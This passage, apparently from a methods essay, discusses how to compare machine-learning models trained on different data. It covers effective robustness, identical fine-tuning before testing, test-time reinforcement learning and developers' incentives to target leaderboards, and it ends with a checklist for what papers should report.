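Some leaderboards accept models with different training data and list the data next to the score. Matbench Discovery does this for models that predict whether a proposed crystal would be stable. In slides by Chiang (2025), an early model trained on about 155,000 materials had an F1 of 0.333 (on a scale from 0 to 1), while eqV2 M, trained on about 102 million structures, had 0.917. Most of those structures came from the dataset that Meta introduced in *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (2024). The early model also had a much simpler design, so it isn't possible to tell from the scores how much of the difference came from data. By late 2026, the leading model had trained on about 113 million structures from four collections.

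The project's code repository also uses the labels "compliant" and "non-compliant", according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. They apparently distinguish models that kept to the benchmark's permitted training data from those that did not. Such labels take very little effort to add and let readers compare models trained on similar data. But if a new method has only been trained with extra data, readers still can't tell how it would perform without that data.

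Leaving out a competitor that used extra data is a worse way to make a comparison fair. In *Prompt Learning via Meta-Regularization*, Park, Ko and Kim (2024) introduced ProMetaR, a form of prompt tuning for CLIP that also learns inputs to the image network. They trained it on 16 ImageNet images per class, then tested it without further training on four altered versions of ImageNet. They say that ProMetaR has the best average accuracy and that, for fairness, the comparison leaves out UNIGRAM, which had pretrained its prompts on large extra datasets. But their table includes UNIGRAM, with an average of 60.80% against ProMetaR's 60.77%.

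A difference of 0.03 points is far too small to matter, and Park and colleagues had a legitimate concern about the extra data. But they were inconsistent about excluding methods that used it. In another test, on classes that did not appear in training, they kept UNIGRAM in the comparison and reported that ProMetaR beat it without external data. That comparison is useful because extra data can't explain ProMetaR's lead. But including such a competitor only when it loses makes the new method look better than it is. Park and colleagues could have kept UNIGRAM in both comparisons with a note about its data, or retrained it without the extra datasets.

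### Adjusting for ordinary accuracy

Statistical adjustment avoids retraining the models being compared. The best-known version in computer vision is effective robustness, which Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Image classifiers that do well on ImageNet usually also do well on altered versions of it, such as sketches of the same objects. A high score on sketches may therefore mean only that a classifier is good in general. Effective robustness measures how far a classifier's accuracy on the altered data exceeds what its ImageNet accuracy predicts.

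To calculate it, researchers test many baseline models on an ordinary reference dataset and on the altered one. They convert each accuracy p, written as a fraction, to logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), because the relationship between the two accuracies is close to a straight line on this scale. They then fit the line. For a new model with accuracy x on the reference dataset:

predicted accuracy = logit⁻¹(w × logit(x) + b)

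effective robustness = measured accuracy − predicted accuracy

Here w and b are the slope and intercept of the line, and logit⁻¹ converts the result back to an accuracy.

Taori and colleagues found that most interventions meant to make classifiers robust had little effect on this measure. Among the more accurate models, those with positive effective robustness had mostly been trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet training set, but extra data did not help every model. With ImageNet as the reference dataset, later studies reported much larger gains for CLIP and similar models.

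That choice of reference favours models that did not train on ImageNet. Suppose w = 1 and b = −0.6, and that two models each score 60% on sketches. The model trained on ImageNet scores 75% on ImageNet, so its predicted score on sketches is 62.2% and its effective robustness is −2.2 points. The other model trained on captioned photographs from Flickr and scores 60% on ImageNet, so its predicted score is 45.2% and its effective robustness is +14.8 points. The models are equally accurate on sketches, but the Flickr model looks far more robust because it did not train on ImageNet. With a Flickr test set as the reference, the ImageNet model could look more robust instead.

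Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found this reversal in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* when they compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned Flickr photographs. The altered dataset was ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble ImageNet. The YFCC models seemed more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when the reference was a YFCC test set.

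Their solution uses a reference dataset for each source of training data. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two reference datasets, then

predicted accuracy = logit⁻¹(w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b)

Shi and colleagues fitted this equation to models trained on ImageNet, on YFCC and on mixtures of the two, then did the same with LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. The table shows effective robustness in percentage points, averaged over four altered datasets.

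| Comparison | Models trained on | ImageNet as the only reference | Both references |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| ImageNet and LAION | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The LAION models' advantage over the ImageNet models fell from 11.0 points to almost nothing. Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models used without fine-tuning generally have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers.

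The zeros in the table are partly a product of the method. Fitting an equation to a set of models pushes their average error towards zero, and adding a second reference dataset can only improve the fit. Models left out of the fitting provide a better test. For publicly released CLIP models trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.59 points to 1.30 with the second reference. But on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other depictions of objects, it was still 7.49. The second reference therefore explains most of the apparent gain, but perhaps not all of it.

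Models with an effective robustness of zero can still differ in accuracy on the altered data. A LAION model might recognise many more sketches than an ImageNet model but have zero effective robustness, because its accuracy on LAION images predicted this. For someone who needs to sort sketches, the direct-transfer score, D, is the relevant measure. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a training method has improved robustness beyond what the data explain.

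The method also requires many models and is limited in scope. Shi and colleagues used more than 100 models for each of these comparisons, which each covered only two training datasets. They had no human labels for the YFCC and LAION test sets, so they created labels by matching captions to ImageNet's class names. They also had to know what every model had trained on, which rules out models with undisclosed data. Sketches may also be familiar to a model that has trained on billions of web images.

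### Fine-tuning every model before the test

Another remedy is to give every model the same preparation for the test, while leaving differences in pretraining as they are. In their ICLR 2025 study, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used this method to remove the effect of task exposure. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested it much more widely in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*.

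Zhang and colleagues took 61 language models from six families, with between 70 million and 14 billion weights, and 24 benchmarks covering subjects such as language understanding, common sense, mathematics and medicine. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training split, using LoRA for five passes through the data. They tried three learning rates and kept the version that scored best on a validation split. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They compared the resulting rankings with those from direct evaluation, which tests the models as released.

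Kendall's τ was used to measure how well two benchmarks agreed. If there are no ties, τ is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

The average τ between benchmarks was 0.52 under direct evaluation and 0.76 after fine-tuning, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. If we ignore ties, this means that two benchmarks ranked an average of 24% of model pairs in opposite orders under direct evaluation, and 12% after fine-tuning. The change was greatest for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, whose average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

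Showing the models five worked examples in the prompt raised the average τ to 0.61. This achieved over a third of the improvement with far fewer resources.

The choice of benchmarks may have slightly favoured fine-tuning over direct evaluation. Zhang and colleagues dropped five benchmarks on which more than 20% of models, mostly very small ones, did not improve after fine-tuning. They also dropped one that, under direct evaluation, ranked models in the opposite direction to nearly all the others. They attributed this to an unusual prompt. Dropping that benchmark would have made direct evaluation look better, so the exclusions did not all favour fine-tuning.

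Identical fine-tuning is also sometimes impractical, because many newer benchmarks have no training split and some companies do not let outsiders fine-tune their models easily. Zhang and colleagues respond that benchmark designers should supply training data and that companies should make fine-tuning possible. They also argue that the extra cost per benchmark is partly offset, because fewer benchmarks are needed when a ranking carries over from one to others.

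### A version that needs no training set

Another problem with fine-tuning before the test is that the result depends on the training data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, varied by over 16 points depending on the collection.

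Their alternative trains a model on one labelled example and the benchmark's questions, without the answers. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model first practises on the labelled example, which mainly teaches it the format. It then answers each benchmark question 32 times. The most common answer counts as correct, and training rewards the attempts that gave it.

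Wang and Heckel tested this procedure on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA. The correlation between the models' results on the two benchmarks rose from 0.58 to 0.91. For one small model on GSM8K, the procedure took 6.6 times as long as direct evaluation, while ordinary fine-tuning before the test took about 32 times as long.

Training on the test questions might improve the model on those questions alone. Wang and Heckel checked this by training on half of MATH500 and testing on the other half. The models scored almost as well on the new questions, which is good evidence against memorisation. The procedure is still not direct transfer, because it uses unlabelled target data.

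The labelled example matters more for unfamiliar tasks. On a set of clinical cases, a model trained without it learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time and scored 25.0%. That answer was always the most common one, so the model kept earning rewards for it. Majority voting also works badly for writing code, where two correct programs may look completely different.

Wang and Heckel tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason about mathematics. According to the original papers, these models scored an average of 27 points higher than their shared base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The gap almost disappeared after every model had gone through the new procedure. Wang and Heckel suggest that many reported gains came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. A model trained on the output of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 was one exception and kept its lead.

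Another possible explanation is that the new procedure closed the gap by teaching the base model what the fine-tuned models had already learned. Many of them had been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and the procedure gives the base model roughly the same kind of training. The experiment can't distinguish this from a mere change of format. The two sets of scores also came from different tests. For a smaller Llama model, the original paper reported 50.0% on MATH500 for the fine-tuned version and 0.6% for the base. Wang and Heckel measured 46.3% and 40.5% after their procedure. The base model's rise shows that its original score was a poor measure of its ability, but the fine-tuned version's fall suggests that test settings also affected the comparison.

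### Developers' incentives

Developers have a reason to train for a benchmark if a high score attracts customers. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, treats this as a game in which a benchmark designer chooses how to test the models. Each developer has a model with some underlying quality and decides how much to spend on raising its score on that benchmark.

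The paper proves that current benchmarks lead to a game with no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever the developers choose, at least one could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose, for example, that two developers have similar models and only first place brings a reward. Whichever is behind can take the lead by spending a little more, which gives the other a reason to respond. Once they are spending more than first place is worth, one gives up and the winner can cut its spending. That makes it worthwhile for the other to return, so the spending never settles.

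Fine-tuning every model before the test reduces the benefit of spending on test preparation, because the designer gives every competitor similar preparation. Under what the paper describes as mild conditions, the game then has exactly one equilibrium, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

This is another reason to use the method, even if developers have not yet trained for a particular benchmark. But the proof assumes that each model has a single underlying quality, which poorly describes a model that is better at medicine and worse at mathematics. The proof also does not show how much preparation a real benchmark would need to provide to make special training no longer worthwhile.

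### Potential or present performance

Fine-tuning all models in the same way compares their fine-tuned scores, but it doesn't correct the comparison of their direct-transfer scores, and the two comparisons can rank models differently. Suppose that model A scores 40 as released and 80 after fine-tuning, while model B scores 70 and 75. A company with thousands of labelled examples should choose A because it can fine-tune the model, while someone who wants to use a model immediately should choose B.

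Zhang and colleagues use fine-tuning to measure what they call a model's potential, and recommend direct evaluation for deciding whether a model is ready to use. Their case for fine-tuning is strongest when a developer is choosing a base model to adapt, because the model that does best before adaptation may not do best afterwards.

*Position* (2025), a paper in favour of testing models through AI competitions, argues that generalisation should mean performing well on tasks that are entirely new to the model. A test after fine-tuning can't measure this, because fine-tuning makes every task familiar. Direct evaluation on a public benchmark often can't either, because some models have already been trained on similar tasks. Hidden tasks, like those in Chinese BabyLM, come closer to this standard because developers can't prepare for specific questions, though a model may still have been trained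 on the same type of task.

Fine-tuning models identically reduces differences in task exposure, but the models still differ in how much pretraining data they had and how close it was to the target data. Researchers need to match the pretraining data as well before they can credit a better result to the architecture or the training method. Paired controls trained from scratch don't replace this step, because they can't show how a competitor would perform with the same pretraining data.

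### What agreement between rankings shows

Agreement between benchmarks is not enough to show that a ranking is valid. Ranking the 61 models by their number of weights would give the same order for every benchmark, and a τ of 1, without testing any of the models.

This matters because size and pretraining computation explain much of the agreement that Zhang and colleagues found. When they reduced all the fine-tuned scores to a few underlying factors, one factor accounted for 86% of the variation, compared with 70% under direct evaluation. Models with more pretraining computation tended to score higher on that factor. They also repeated the comparison for models of similar size. The table shows the average τ between benchmarks.

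| Model size, in billions of weights | Direct evaluation | After identical fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Fine-tuning improved agreement in every group, so the benefit does not come only from separating large models from small ones. But for models with 7 to 8 billion weights, τ was still only 0.28, so two benchmarks would agree on the order of about 64% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Someone choosing between two models of that size would learn little from a benchmark other than the one they cared about. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since models of the same size often have similar scores and a few test questions can reverse their order.

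Two model families make the role of computation clearer. The eight Pythia models all trained on 300 billion tokens and differ mainly in size. Fine-tuning raised the agreement between benchmarks on their ranking from 0.25 to 0.88, and the main factor put them exactly in order of size. Larger models should do better when the training data are the same, so we have independent reason to expect this order, and recovering it is evidence of validity. For the Yi models, whose pretraining computation differed by only about a factor of two, agreement barely rose, from 0.25 to 0.30.

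Zhang and colleagues also compared the rankings with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and does not depend on benchmark questions. They calculated it for documents from 2025, which the models could not have seen in training. Among base models, the ranking by perplexity before fine-tuning was close to the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. The agreement therefore reflects something the models had before fine-tuning. But perplexity also falls with size and computation, so this test has the same weakness as the overall figure of 0.76.

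The evidence supports using identical fine-tuning to rank models that differ greatly in pretraining computation, if the goal is to adapt them to a new task. The evidence is much weaker for choosing between models of similar size. A more demanding test would rank similar-sized models on public benchmarks, then check whether the ranking predicts which does best after adaptation to private tasks. To test performance without adaptation, researchers would need to leave the models unchanged and use tasks that none of them had been trained on.

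### What a paper should report

Most of these problems are easier to handle when a paper describes its data and choices fully. BabyLM already requires a datasheet for any custom corpus, and BabyLM's website asks teams to enter their training settings in a standard form. A paper that compares models across datasets should report:

- **Scores:** S, F and D on the same target test split with the same metric, wherever possible. S and F should come from the same architecture and target data, with settings suited to each.
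- **Pretraining data:** every source and its amount, including the data behind frozen components and helper models. The paper should give both the number of different examples and the total number processed, and mark competitors that used other data instead of leaving them out.
- **Overlap checks:** how the researchers searched for test items in the pretraining data, how many they found, and the score without them. If they could not search, the paper should describe the overlap as unknown.
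- **Checkpoint choice:** which dataset and split they used to choose the checkpoint, and whether they also used it to choose prompts, thresholds or training data. If they used the target, they should add the score of a checkpoint chosen without it.
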